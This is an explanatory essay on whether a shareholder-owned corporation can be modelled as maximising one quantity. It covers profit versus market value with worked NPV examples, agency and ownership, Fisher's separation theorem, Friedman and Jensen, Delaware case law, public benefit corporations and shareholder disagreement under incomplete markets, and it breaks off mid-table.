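# Profit, market value and whether a shareholder-owned corporation can be modelled as optimising one quantity

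## Profit, market value and control in a shareholder-owned corporation

A shareholder-owned corporation is a business that the law treats as a person in its own right, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court. The people who supply its capital hold shares, which normally carry votes and a claim on the money left after the firm has paid everyone else. Almost all large firms in market economies take this form. Economists commonly model such a firm as maximising its profit or its market value, and some writers on AI treat the corporation as an existing example of a single-quantity optimiser, a system that chooses whatever makes one quantity, specified in advance, as large as possible. Whether the description fits depends partly on which quantity is meant, because a firm can raise its profit while lowering its market value, or the reverse.

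### Profit and value

Profit is revenue minus costs over a stated period, as measured in the firm's accounts. Earnings per share (EPS) is that profit divided by the number of shares, so one can change without the other. A firm that earns 300 and has 100 shares has an EPS of 3. If it buys back ten shares and still earns 300, its EPS rises to 3.33.

Measures of value are instead based on expected future cash. Money that arrives later is worth less than the same amount today, because an investor could invest today's money in the meantime, and risky money is worth less than safe money. Analysts allow for both by discounting. At a discount rate *r*, the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, an amount *C* that arrives in *t* years is worth *C*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. The net present value (NPV) of a project is the discounted value of its expected future cash minus its cost. The textbook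 rule, as OpenStax gives it, is to accept a project with a positive NPV and reject one with a negative NPV.

A firm's fundamental value is calculated in the same way, as the present value of all the cash it can be expected to pay its shareholders: *D*₁/(1 + *r*) + *D*₂/(1 + *r*)² + …, where *D*₁ is next year's expected payment and *D*₂ is the following year's. Nobody can observe this value because it depends on forecasts. Market value (also called valuation or market capitalisation) is the share price times the number of shares, and anyone can look it up for a firm on a stock exchange. For a private firm, it is the value implied by the latest share sale. If an investor pays 10 for 1% of the shares, the firm's valuation is 1,000, even if no other share changes hands that year.

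Suppose there is no tax and the firm with 100 shares and an expected profit of 300 considers a research project. The project costs 100 now, all of it charged against this year's profit, and brings in 60 at the end of each of the next three years. This year's profit falls from 300 to 200 and EPS from 3 to 2. At a 10% discount rate, the three payments are worth 54.5, 49.6 and 45.1 today, or 149.2 together. Subtracting the cost gives an NPV of 49.2, so the project raises fundamental value by about 49, or 0.49 a share. A manager maximising this year's profit would therefore reject a project that one maximising fundamental value would accept.

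Part of this conflict comes from accounting. If the firm had spent the 100 on a machine, it would have paid out the same cash, but its accountants would normally have spread the cost over the machine's life, and this year's profit would not have fallen.

| | Cash | Profit, cost charged at once | Profit, cost spread over three years | Residual income, cost spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
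| Year 1 | 60 | 60 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 60 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 60 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| Present value at 10% | 49.2 | 49.2 | 66.3 | 49.2 |

The last column links profit to value through residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital tied up in the business. The charge is the discount rate times the book value (the value of the assets in the accounts, net of debts) at the start of the year. The machine starts at a book value of 100 and loses a third of that each year, so the charges are 10, 6.7 and 3.3. *Formal Equity Valuation* (Ohlson and Rueangsuwan, 2026) sets out the result that a firm's value equals its current book value plus the present value of its expected residual income. For the machine, that present value is 49.2, which equals the project's NPV, and it is also 49.2 for the research project. A full forecast of profits, with a charge for capital,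 therefore gives the same answer as a forecast of cash, although a single year's profit does not.

Investors nonetheless rely heavily on near-term profit, and Ohlson and Rueangsuwan argue that they are right to centre valuations in practice on forecasts of EPS and the ratio of price to expected EPS. In one of their examples, a steadily growing firm with a 9% discount rate, a book value of 40% of market value and a dividend yield of 2% should trade at roughly 20 times next year's expected EPS. This shortcut works when next year's EPS is representative of later years. An investor who mistook the research project's cost for a permanent fall of 1 in EPS, and applied that multiple, would lower their valuation of the share by about 20, when the project actually adds 0.49 to its value. The definitions allow errors of this kind, but it takes evidence to establish whether real share prices contain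 them.

Managers can also disagree about the discount rate, because adjusting it for risk requires judgement. The project's NPV is 26 at a rate of 20% and falls to zero at about 36%. Two managers who both want to maximise fundamental value can therefore make different choices.

### Who owns and who decides

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in business corporations across all major market economies: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management delegated to a board, and ownership by investors. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put into their shares, because the firm's lenders cannot claim their personal assets. This makes it sensible to own small stakes in many firms without watching any of them closely, whereas a shareholder with unlimited liability would want to follow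 the firm's decisions in person.

Shareholders who want their money back must sell their shares to somebody else. They cannot withdraw part of the firm's assets, so the firm carries on with those assets intact. Because shareholders are not personally liable for the firm's debts, a share is worth the same whoever holds it, and the market can quote one price for all of them. Employees, suppliers and lenders have contracts that fix what they receive, and shareholders get what remains after those contracts are paid, so economists call them the residual claimants.

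Thousands of owners who change from day to day cannot run a business, so they elect a board of directors. Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies, and the state's *General Corporation Law* places the management of the corporation under the board's direction. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director with or without cause, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. The board hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers. Shareholders vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they do not set prices or choose products.

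When many shareholders own a firm's shares and hired managers run it, economists call the arrangement the separation of ownership and control. It creates an agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for others to serve their interests when they cannot fully observe or direct that person. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, takes ownership to mean the right to make the decisions that no contract has settled, together with a claim on the residual income. Shareholders are the worst placed to exercise ownership, but Langlois argues that managers already have so much day-to-day power that formal ownership would free them to pursue their own ends. Some legal scholars reply that shareholders own only their shares and that nobody owns the corporation. This disagreement matters little for what follows, since on either account shareholders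 elect the board and receive the residual income.

Many shareholders are themselves agents for someone else. The OECD counts 44,000 listed companies with a combined market value of $125 trillion, and institutional investors such as pension funds and asset managers hold 47% of their shares (OECD, 2025). The OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* reports that asset managers alone held 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom in 2024. A worker's savings may thus pass through a pension fund and an asset manager before they reach a company, whose board then relies on executives, and an agency problem can arise at every step.

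Index funds, which hold every company on a published list, have particularly little incentive to supervise those companies. The OECD points out that if such a fund spends money to improve one company, its fee income rises only slightly, because that company is a small part of its holdings. An index fund is an extreme case of a diversified shareholder, an investor who holds shares in many firms, often including rivals. Index funds' votes can still matter. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 held less than 0.02% of the oil company Exxon Mobil but won three seats on its board because large institutions, including index funds, backed its candidates.

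The picture of scattered owners facing powerful managers fits the United States and Britain better than most places. The top three shareholders together own a majority of the shares in 44% of listed firms worldwide, according to OECD data reported by the business school IESE. Armour and colleagues note that in Brazil, France, Germany and Italy, even listed firms have traditionally had a controlling shareholder, such as a family, the state or another company. Managers of these firms know whom they answer to, and the sharper conflict is often between the controlling shareholder and the small shareholders.

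### Three meanings of "maximises"

"The firm maximises X" can be a claim about the firm's design, its aims or its behaviour. People mix up these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The design claim is that the firm's founders, or the law, meant it to maximise X. Founders seldom commit to anything so definite. A Delaware charter typically permits any lawful business, though some founders write a social objective into the charter, using special legal forms such as the public benefit corporation. In 2022 the members of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law, approved a statement of the corporate objective for its *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*. Under this statement, a corporation should "enhance" its economic value while obeying the law, and should do so for the shareholders'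 benefit in states that have no statute on the interests of other groups. The drafters treat states with such a statute separately, as Bainbridge (2023) explains in *A Critique of The American Law Institute's Draft Restatement*. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) called the formulation confusing and flawed, and the law article *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* rejects the historical, doctrinal and theoretical grounds for giving corporations a purpose at all.

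Even at face value, the Institute's wording is weaker than a command to maximise. Enhancing value means increasing it, which many different decisions would do, and economic value is not the same as today's share price. Courts do not require directors to find the maximum either. *The Delaware Way*, a guide published by the state, says directors must consider which legal and ethical course will produce the best outcome for stockholders. But if a majority of the board has no conflict of interest and acts with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly. A board that picks the second-best project after an honest discussion has broken no law. Armour and colleagues argue that maximising the current share price, read literally, neither describes corporate law nor gives it an attractive goal, since shareholders could then gain $1 by costing workers or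 lenders $2. They find it more sensible to read the slogan as a claim that pursuing shareholder returns is generally the best means for corporate law to serve society as a whole, and they treat the truth of that claim as an open empirical question.

The aim claim is about people: it says that the firm's decision-makers are trying to make X as large as possible. As Langlois recounts, the economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that only people can have goals and that a corporation is merely an artificial person. Six years later Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction at the centre of a web of contracts. On that view, "the company wants growth" can only be shorthand for what some of its people want. The chief executive, the sales director and the head of research may want different things. Evidence for or against the aim claim includes the calculations managers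 use, the terms of their pay and, above all, what they choose when two measures conflict, as they do over the research project.

The as-if claim is that the firm makes the choices it would make if somebody were maximising X, whether or not anybody has X in mind. If a hundred bakeries each set prices by adding a customary markup to the cost of flour and labour, those with markups far too high will lose their customers, those with markups far too low will run out of money, and after some years the survivors will cluster near the most profitable markup. An economist who assumed that bakers maximise profit would predict the surviving prices quite well, but would be wrong about how any baker chose them. The claim has content only if X is fixed beforehand, because given enough freedom to choose the quantity afterwards, one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something.

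Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If a chief executive buys up rivals for the prestige of running a bigger firm, the aim claim is false of that firm, whatever the law was intended to achieve. Managers may sincerely pursue fundamental value but forecast so badly that their choices do not resemble maximisation. The bakers satisfy the as-if claim without having the aim. Later evidence may therefore support one claim about corporations and count against another, so anyone comparing a corporation with an AI system has to specify which claim they are relying on.

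### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about what firms pursue concerns four questions. The first is whether the owners want the same thing. Owners who differ in age, patience and taste may still all prefer a higher market value, because each can spend the gain as they like, but some also care about pollution or own shares in the firm's competitors. The second is whether managers deliver what the owners want, if the owners do agree, given that most shareholders can see little of what managers do and many funds supervise them weakly. The third is whether the share price measures what the owners want, or can rise while the cash the firm will eventually pay out shrinks. The fourth is whether competition leads to profit maximisation even when managers neither know nor care what would maximise profit, by removing firms that fall too far short.

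## The view that market value is the one objective shareholders share

The case for a single objective starts from a result that the American economist Irving Fisher worked out around 1930. A retired owner of a firm may want cash now, while a younger one saving for old age can wait. If both can borrow, lend and sell their shares freely, they will both want the firm to follow the plan with the highest value. Economists call this result the separation theorem, because it separates the firm's choice of investments from each owner's choice of when to spend.

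### Fisher's separation result

Suppose a firm must choose between two plans. Plan A pays its owners 100 today, plan B pays them 121 a year from now, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. An impatient owner does better under plan B, because they can borrow 110 to spend today and repay the loan with interest from the firm's payment next year. Plan A would give them only 100 to spend today. A patient owner also does better under plan B, since lending out the 100 from plan A would bring in only 110 next year.

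| The owner wants to spend | Under plan A | Under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything today | 100 today | 110 today |
| 50 today and the rest next year | 50 today, 55 next year | 50 today, 66 next year |
| Everything next year | 110 next year | 121 next year |

If a plan has a present value of *V*, an owner can afford any combination of spending today (*c*₀) and next year (*c*₁) such that *c*₀ + *c*₁/1.10 is at most *V*. *V* is 100 for plan A and 121/1.10, or 110, for plan B. An owner can therefore afford any combination under plan B that they could afford under plan A, with at least 10 left over. Any owner who prefers more money to less prefers plan B, and the manager can know this without knowing how patient any owner is.

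Small shareholders can get cash from plan B without a bank. If the firm announces plan B and the market values it at 110, someone with 1% of the shares can sell them for 1.10, whereas plan A would have paid 1. The owners agree on value here, and they would be wrong to judge the plans by this year's profit.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Owners can borrow and lend at the same rate, without fees or taxes. If borrowing cost 25%, an impatient owner could raise only 96.8 against plan B and would prefer plan A, unless the shares could be sold at their full value.
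- Everyone agrees on what each plan will pay.
- The payments are certain, or else people can trade every risk attached to them. In incomplete markets, where some future risks cannot be insured or traded, there may be no market price at which to compare the plans.
- The firm is too small for its choice to change interest rates, wages or the prices its owners pay as customers.
- The plans affect the owners only through the money these shares bring them, and leave their surroundings, their consciences and their other investments untouched.

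Hart and Zingales (2022) give a more general version of the argument in *The New Corporate Governance*. In a perfectly competitive economy with complete markets and no harm to outsiders, a rise in one firm's value makes its shareholders richer and leaves everyone else no better or worse off, so even shareholders who care about other people would vote for it. The same follows if contracts fully protect workers, customers, suppliers and lenders from the firm's decisions. Under these conditions, a firm's value to its shareholders is also its entire contribution to society, because if the firm vanished, the shareholders would lose that amount and nobody else would lose anything.

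No real economy meets these conditions, but Hart and Zingales regard some of the departures as minor. A shareholder who buys the firm's product might in theory prefer a lower price to a higher profit, but Hart and Zingales know of no case in which shareholders have pressed a firm to cut prices for that reason. Their main objection is that shareholders can disagree about pollution and other harms to outsiders.

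### From the owners' wishes to the manager's instructions

Fisher's result identifies what owners would want but doesn't explain why a manager should pursue it. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that an executive is an employee of the business's owners and has a duty to run it according to their wishes, which "generally will be to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. He allows exceptions, such as a corporation set up to run a hospital, whose manager would aim to provide care. His argument therefore rests on the principle that a manager should follow the owners' instructions, and it assumes that most owners want profit.

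Friedman's best-known argument compares corporate good works to taxation. If an executive spends $10 million more on reducing pollution than the law or the firm's own interests require, the money has to come from shareholders as lower returns, from customers as higher prices, or from employees as lower wages. Any of them could have spent their share on reducing pollution if they wanted to, so the executive makes a difference only by spending the money in a way they would not have chosen. Friedman argues that this amounts to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected governments. Friedman also doubts that executives would do it well, since skill in running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

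Much of what companies call social responsibility is consistent with this argument. A large employer in a small town may gain by paying for local amenities, because they help it attract workers and may reduce its wage bill. Friedman objects only to calling such spending social responsibility. Such spending makes it hard to test whether firms maximise value, because an outsider can seldom tell whether a generous company is giving up money or investing it.

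The argument has a gap when owners disagree. If some want less pollution and others want more cash, "do what the owners want" is not a single instruction. Friedman discusses this briefly when writing about a shareholder campaign at General Motors, and says the activists were trying to make other shareholders pay for causes against their will. Fisher's theorem can fill the gap when its assumptions hold, because every owner then has more to spend if the firm is worth more. They can all agree on maximising value and then support whatever causes they like. But the theorem supports maximising value, while Friedman writes mostly about profits. The research project in the earlier example lowers this year's profit but raises the firm's value, so owners of the kind Fisher described would want it.

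Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues for a single objective on different grounds. Jensen criticises stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with an interest in the firm, including workers, customers and local communities. Jensen argues that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension", so a manager told to maximise several things has no way to decide.

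Suppose the manager of a bakery chain is told to maximise both profit and market share. Cutting the price of a loaf from 5 to 4 brings in enough customers to raise both. Cutting it again, from 4 to 3, raises market share but reduces profit. The instructions rule out a price of 5 but do not settle the choice between 4 and 3. To choose, the manager needs to know how much profit a percentage point of market share is worth. Once the owners supply that figure, the manager is maximising one quantity, a weighted sum of profit and market share. Without it, the owners cannot show that any price from 3 to 4 was a bad choice. Jensen's concern is therefore partly about accountability, since a manager with many objectives can point to one that went well.

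This is a good argument for having a rate of exchange between goals, but it does not single out market value, since a weighted sum of profit and jobs would satisfy it equally well. A firm can also decide without maximising anything, for example by setting a minimum for each goal and taking the first plan that meets them all. To justify market value in particular, Jensen relies on a separate claim from economics, that when there are no monopolies and no harms to outsiders, society does best if every firm maximises its total market value. This total includes the market value of the firm's debt as well as its shares, so Jensen's rule avoids the objection that Armour and colleagues raise against maximising the share price alone, at least where the losers are lenders.

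In *Shareholder Primacy*, the economist David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, argues that executives should act in the interest of shareholders rather than workers or customers, because market prices do not protect shareholders in the same way. If a firm makes its jobs less pleasant, it has to pay more to attract workers, and if it makes its products worse, it has to charge less, so both effects fall on its own costs and revenue. But if executives overpay themselves, shareholders can escape only by selling at a price that already reflects the loss. In a follow-up, *Arguments Against My Previous Post*, he compares shareholders to workers who could quit only by finding a replacement. He concedes that workers and customers are imperfectly protected, since workers who have learned skills that only one employer needs, or customers who have spent years learning one company's software, cannot leave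 without a loss.

### What pushes managers towards market value

These arguments are about what managers should do. A manager might agree with them all and still build a grand headquarters that lowers the firm's market value. The claim that firms actually maximise market value therefore requires some mechanism that makes managers care about it.

Takeovers put the most direct pressure on managers to keep market value high. Suppose a badly run firm has a market value of 1,000 and would be worth 1,300 under better managers. A bidder who buys all the shares for 1,150 and replaces the managers gains 150, and the old shareholders gain 150 too. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to keep the share price high enough that no bidder could profit from a takeover. David Friedman calls takeover bids "a stockholder primacy rule with teeth" and thinks they work better than shareholder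 votes. Someone with a hundred of a company's million shares has little reason to study how it should be run, whereas a bidder could make a fortune by doing so.

The threat of a takeover has limits. In the example, if finding a target, hiring advisers and winning over shareholders cost a bidder about 100, managers could waste that much value without attracting a bid. Disclosure rules add to the cost, because shareholders who learn that someone is building a stake will hold out for a higher price. Boards can also adopt a rights plan, or "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder's stake passes a set level. At some companies a hostile bid is hopeless. For example, Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of Meta's equity but controls a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

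Paying managers in shares ties their own wealth to the share price. An executive with $20 million of company stock loses $2 million when the price falls by 10%. In *From Managers to Markets*, a history of how American companies came to focus on shareholder wealth, Park (2022) reports that these companies mostly paid executives a fixed salary in the 1960s and 1970s. By the 1990s, shares and options (rights to buy shares later at a set price) made up close to half of the average chief executive's pay. Park also notes a dispute over whether such pay followed performance, since the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that boards under managers' influence had set it to suit the managers.

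Activist investors, often hedge funds, buy a small stake in a company and campaign for changes, relying on larger shareholders to vote with them. This lets them threaten managers without having to buy the whole company. Engine No. 1 used this approach at Exxon Mobil.

Some large shareholders are committed to financial goals by law or by their own policies. A 1974 federal law on workplace pensions requires those who run the plans to act only to provide benefits to members, and the US Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means financial benefits. Hart and Zingales point out that an ordinary investment fund that announced it would give up returns for the sake of the climate would risk losing every such plan as a customer. They also found that the voting guidelines of four of the five largest mutual fund families promised to pursue economic or shareholder value. The fifth, Fidelity, referred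 to shareholders' interests without saying that these had to be economic. However, guidelines are weaker evidence than votes, and index funds gain little from supervising any one company closely.

Park argues that the usual explanations for the focus on shareholder wealth omit the most important pressure. In the two decades after the Second World War, large American companies paid for most of their investment out of their own earnings. Internal sources supplied 64% of corporate funds from 1946 to 1953 and 73% over the following ten years. Because these companies seldom needed to raise money from investors, they were rarely examined closely, and many shareholders were content with a steady dividend. Managers described themselves as responsible to consumers, employees, shareholders and the public. Xerox, which had a monopoly on plain-paper copiers, gave large sums to the University of Rochester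 and in support of the United Nations.

Park argues that managers were slow to accept the ideas that scholars often credit with ending this era, such as those in Friedman's essay and in Jensen and Meckling's work on managers as agents. Managers fought hostile takeovers throughout the 1980s, and a 1989 survey of boards found that only a small minority of directors strictly believed in putting shareholders first. Pay in shares spread mainly in the 1990s, after the old model had collapsed. Corporate law had hardly changed. The growth of institutional investors fits the dates better, since their share of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 31.1% in 1962 to 39.4% in 1970. But an institution that trades on past price movements puts no pressure on managers, so Park asks what these investors based their trades on.

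Park's answer is earnings forecasts. Investors had known since the 1930s that a share's value depended on future profits, but they doubted that anyone could forecast them, and for decades the federal securities regulator discouraged companies from publishing forecasts. Meanwhile, large companies were learning to make detailed internal budgets and forecasts so they could divide money among their divisions. By the 1960s stock analysts were publishing forecasts too, often with information from the companies' managers. Once a share price reflects a forecast, investors can use the forecast to judge managers. They may conclude that managers who miss a forecast are incompetent and that managers who issue a low one are not trying hard enough. Park argues that managers must then promise growth and deliver it, whatever they believe a corporation is for.

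This is a plausible account of the order of events, but the causes are hard to separate. Institutional investors and earnings forecasts spread together, and each made the other more useful. Park concedes that forecasts had less influence in the 1970s, when most companies were doing badly and investors could hardly single one out for disappointing results. Park observes that American markets rely on projections more than most, and that companies in many other countries face less pressure to put shareholders first. This fits the theory, but ownership could also explain the difference, since a family that controls a German or French company can ignore disappointed analysts.

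If Park is right, managers are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts, which is not quite the same as pressure to maximise market value. A manager can sometimes meet a forecast by cutting a project that would have raised the firm's value.

### What the law requires of directors

Many people believe that managers have no choice because the law obliges companies to maximise profit. They usually cite a dispute at the Ford Motor Company. According to Quimbee's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a case summary for law students, the company paid special dividends of at least $10 million a year from 1913 to 1915. In 1916 Henry Ford, its president and majority shareholder, announced that the company would stop paying them and would put future profits back into the business and into lowering the price of cars. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued.

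In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court declared that companies like Ford exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", but its order was narrower. The trial court had required Ford to pay a dividend and forbidden it to build a new plant. Kawaguchi notes that the Supreme Court upheld the dividend but declined to block the plant. Ford could therefore keep expanding and cutting prices as long as it also paid out some of its spare cash. Rhee (2023) calls the court's statement about stockholder profit a gratuitous remark.

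Ford may not even have been giving up profit. Roe (2021) argues that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed cash to build its River Rouge factory, then said to be the world's largest. High wages helped to keep out union organisers and motivate the assembly-line workers on whom the monopoly depended. Ford could not say this in court without damaging the brand among workers and car buyers, so he talked about benefiting the public. On this reading, the case was a dispute over monopoly profits and is little evidence of how judges would treat a company that really was run as a charity.

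An Illinois court heard a similar complaint in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). The Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team that did not play night games at home, because Philip Wrigley, their president and majority shareholder, refused to install lights. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, claimed that this lost the team money. He alleged that Wrigley considered baseball a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. The court dismissed the case. It suggested that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually drive away fans and lower the stadium's value, but it did not ask whether Wrigley had made that calculation. Since Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, the court would not overrule the directors' decision.

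Their restraint is an example of the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts also do not second-guess an honest and careful board. Unless a shareholder can show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or acting in bad faith, a court asks only whether the decision could have had a rational business purpose. One reason for the rule is that judges are not experts in business. Another is that shareholders with many investments may want each company to take risks that will sometimes go wrong, and directors who could be sued over every failure would be too cautious.

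In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains how such a lenient rule can coexist with a demanding duty. The standard of conduct is what directors are supposed to do, and the standard of review is the test a court applies when somebody sues. Delaware's standard of conduct requires directors to seek to maximise the corporation's value over the long term for the benefit of its shareholders. They may help workers, customers or the wider public if they believe this will make the company more valuable. But under the usual standard of review, a shareholder who merely shows that another decision would have been worth more will lose.

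Directors who admit to another aim can lose in court. The founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist charged for very few of its listings, although eBay, which owned 28.4% of the shares, could see that the site might earn much more. They adopted a rights plan to stop eBay, or anyone who bought its stake, from changing the site's culture after their deaths. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) the Delaware Court of Chancery struck the plan down. In a passage that Hart and Zingales quote, the court wrote that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." But the court did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings, and the founders could still run it much as before.

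Hart and Zingales conclude that the law makes any other goal dangerous, and that the business judgment rule protects only managers who are willing to lie. For example, a retailer that stops using antibiotics in its chickens is safe if its managers say the change will eventually pay off, even if they don't believe it. Legal scholars such as Lynn Stout have replied that a duty so easy to evade hardly exists in practice. Both positions imply that the law constrains the reasons directors give much more than the decisions they make. Park's history supports this, because managers went from treating shareholders as one group among four to watching the share price every day while their legal duties stayed much the same.

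Under takeover law, directors are supposed to pursue something close to fundamental value as they estimate it, even when the market's estimate is lower. When a bidder offered $54 a share for the oil company Unocal in 1985, the board thought the shares were worth about $72, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it to fight off the bid. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the board of Airgas keep its rights plan in place against an offer well above the market price, because the directors believed in good faith that the company was worth more. This deference protects boards with sound long-term plans, but also boards that overvalue their companies, provided they are sincere and have investigated reasonably.

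The exception is a sale of the company for cash. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's board had decided to sell and favoured a bidder who promised to support the price of notes Revlon had recently issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had become auctioneers whose job was to get the best price for shareholders. In such a sale, there is no long-term plan left to protect, and everyone can see the price. This is the clearest case in which American corporate law requires directors to maximise a single quantity.

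*McRitchie* raised the more basic question of what the law means by a shareholder. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of the company's shareholders were diversified and would lose if Meta raised its own profits by harming the rest of the economy. Institutions held 75% of its publicly traded shares, and many had a legal duty to diversify. McRitchie alleged that Meta had put users' engagement ahead of their safety, and contrasted the $5 billion it spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on buying back its own shares in 2021. On his argument, directors who served their actual shareholders would consider the value of everything those shareholders owned.

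Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to people in their capacity as shareholders of that one company. Earlier merger decisions make sense only on this basis. Suppose an investor owns 1% of both the buyer and the target, and the buyer pays 200 more than it needed to. The investor gains 2 on the target and loses 2 on the buyer, and so should not care about the price. Yet Delaware courts examine at length whether the target's shareholders received enough, without asking whether they also own part of the buyer. Directors also do not have to protect the interests a shareholder has as an employee or lender.

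The opinion also gives reasons to doubt that McRitchie's rule would do good. Laster, citing the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, writes that airlines that looked after their shareholders' whole portfolios might reduce pollution, but might also stop competing with one another and raise fares. Founders who prefer McRitchie's rule can write duties to diversified shareholders into their company's charter.

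Fisher derived shareholders' agreement on market value from what owners want, assuming that their other interests are unaffected. Delaware law, as applied in this ruling, does not need that assumption, because it requires directors to serve an imaginary person who owns shares in this company and nothing else. This gives directors a single objective even if most of the real shareholders would be better off with a different one.

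### A corporation with another purpose

The law also allows founders to choose a different objective. Since 2013 Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The board of a company like craigslist could therefore openly defend a decision as serving the public benefit.

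Two of the leading AI companies take this form. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors and, in time, a majority. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's directors and held about 26% of its shares after the reorganisation. OpenAI agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

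On most other questions, the duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. Delaware's statute does not specify how to weigh the three interests against each other, so Jensen's objection to multiple objectives applies fully. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if at least one person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the other people the company affects, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

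A public benefit corporation also still faces most of the pressures towards market value. If it needs outside capital, it must persuade investors that its shares will be worth more later, and employees it pays in shares also hope the price will rise. The form gives directors a legal defence if they turn down a profitable opportunity for the sake of the mission, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will want to.

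## The view that shareholders have no single objective to give the firm

Fisher's separation result holds even when owners differ in patience, but it requires a market price for every payment the firm might make to them. Many risks have no such price. Some owners also care about pollution, and others hold shares in the firm's rivals. So a manager who sincerely wants to do what the owners want may find that they disagree about what the firm should do.

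### When no market price settles the choice

Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of a firm whose cash next year depends on whether oil is expensive or cheap. Ann works for an airline that cuts her pay when oil is expensive, so she values extra money most in that case. Ben works on an oil rig and is short of money when oil is cheap. Ann would pay 0.6 today for a payment of 1 that arrives only if oil is expensive, and 0.3 for one that arrives only if oil is cheap. Ben would pay 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The firm can keep its current plan or switch to an alternative.

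| | Cash if oil is expensive | Cash if oil is cheap | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 50 | 50 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 15 + 30 = 45 |
| Alternative plan | 80 | 30 | 48 + 9 = 57 | 24 + 18 = 42 |

Ann wants the alternative and Ben doesn't. They disagree even though both care only about money and both accept the same forecasts. (The example treats their valuations as fixed, although they would shift somewhat as each owner's income changed.)

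The two owners value the current plan equally because both can trade a safe bond. Each will buy or sell bonds until a guaranteed payment of 1 next year is worth its market price to them, which here is 0.9, so each owner's two figures add up to 0.9. But nobody trades a contract that pays only if oil is expensive, so the owners can value that payment differently. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, state the general result that investors' valuations agree on any pattern of payments they can trade and may differ on every other pattern.

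The manager cannot look up the alternative plan's market value either. The bond price fixes only the sum of the two figures, so observable prices are consistent with any value for the plan between about 27, if income when oil is expensive has almost no market value, and about 72, if it accounts for almost the whole sum. When markets are incomplete, an instruction to maximise market value is therefore not enough to determine which plan the manager should choose.

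A new market would end the disagreement. Suppose people could trade two claims, one that pays 1 if oil is expensive and one that pays 1 if oil is cheap, at prices of 0.5 and 0.4. Under the alternative plan, the owners could sell their extra 30 in the expensive case for 15 and buy the missing 20 in the cheap case for 8. They would then have the current plan's payments and 7 left over, so Ben would vote with Ann.

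Without such a market, the firm needs another way to combine the owners' valuations. Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, propose weighting each owner's private valuation by their initial shareholding. Ann and Ben each own half the firm, so the alternative scores 49.5 against 45 for the current plan, and under this rule the firm should switch. By their own valuations, Ann gains 6 on her half and Ben loses 1.5 on his, so both gain if Ann pays Ben 2 today. The proposal relies on such payments, and Hart and Grossman assume that managers can make them by transferring current income between shareholders.

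Under this rule the right plan depends on who owns the firm. The alternative is the right plan as long as Ann starts with more than 20% of the shares. The manager must also know the owners' private valuations, which they have little reason to report honestly. Ben could claim that the alternative was worth only 38 to him and hold out for a larger payment.

Another weakness of the rule is that Hart and Grossman assume each owner expects the market to value a new plan as that owner does. Ann would expect a price of 57 and Ben a price of 42, so at least one of them would be wrong. Zierhut and Hara report an example by Dierker and Dierker in which all the original owners would be better off if the firm broke the rule and the owners compensated one another. A manager who builds the owners' mistaken forecasts into the firm's objective can therefore leave all of them worse off than they need to be.

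### Four tests of agreement

Zierhut and Hara classify fifty years of work on this problem by when the owners compare plans and whether they can pay one another. Before shares trade, the original owners must consider how a plan will change prices and what they will then buy and sell. After trading has closed, the final owners take their holdings as given, and the firm has already paid for its inputs.

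| | Owners cannot pay one another | Owners can pay one another |
|---|---|---|
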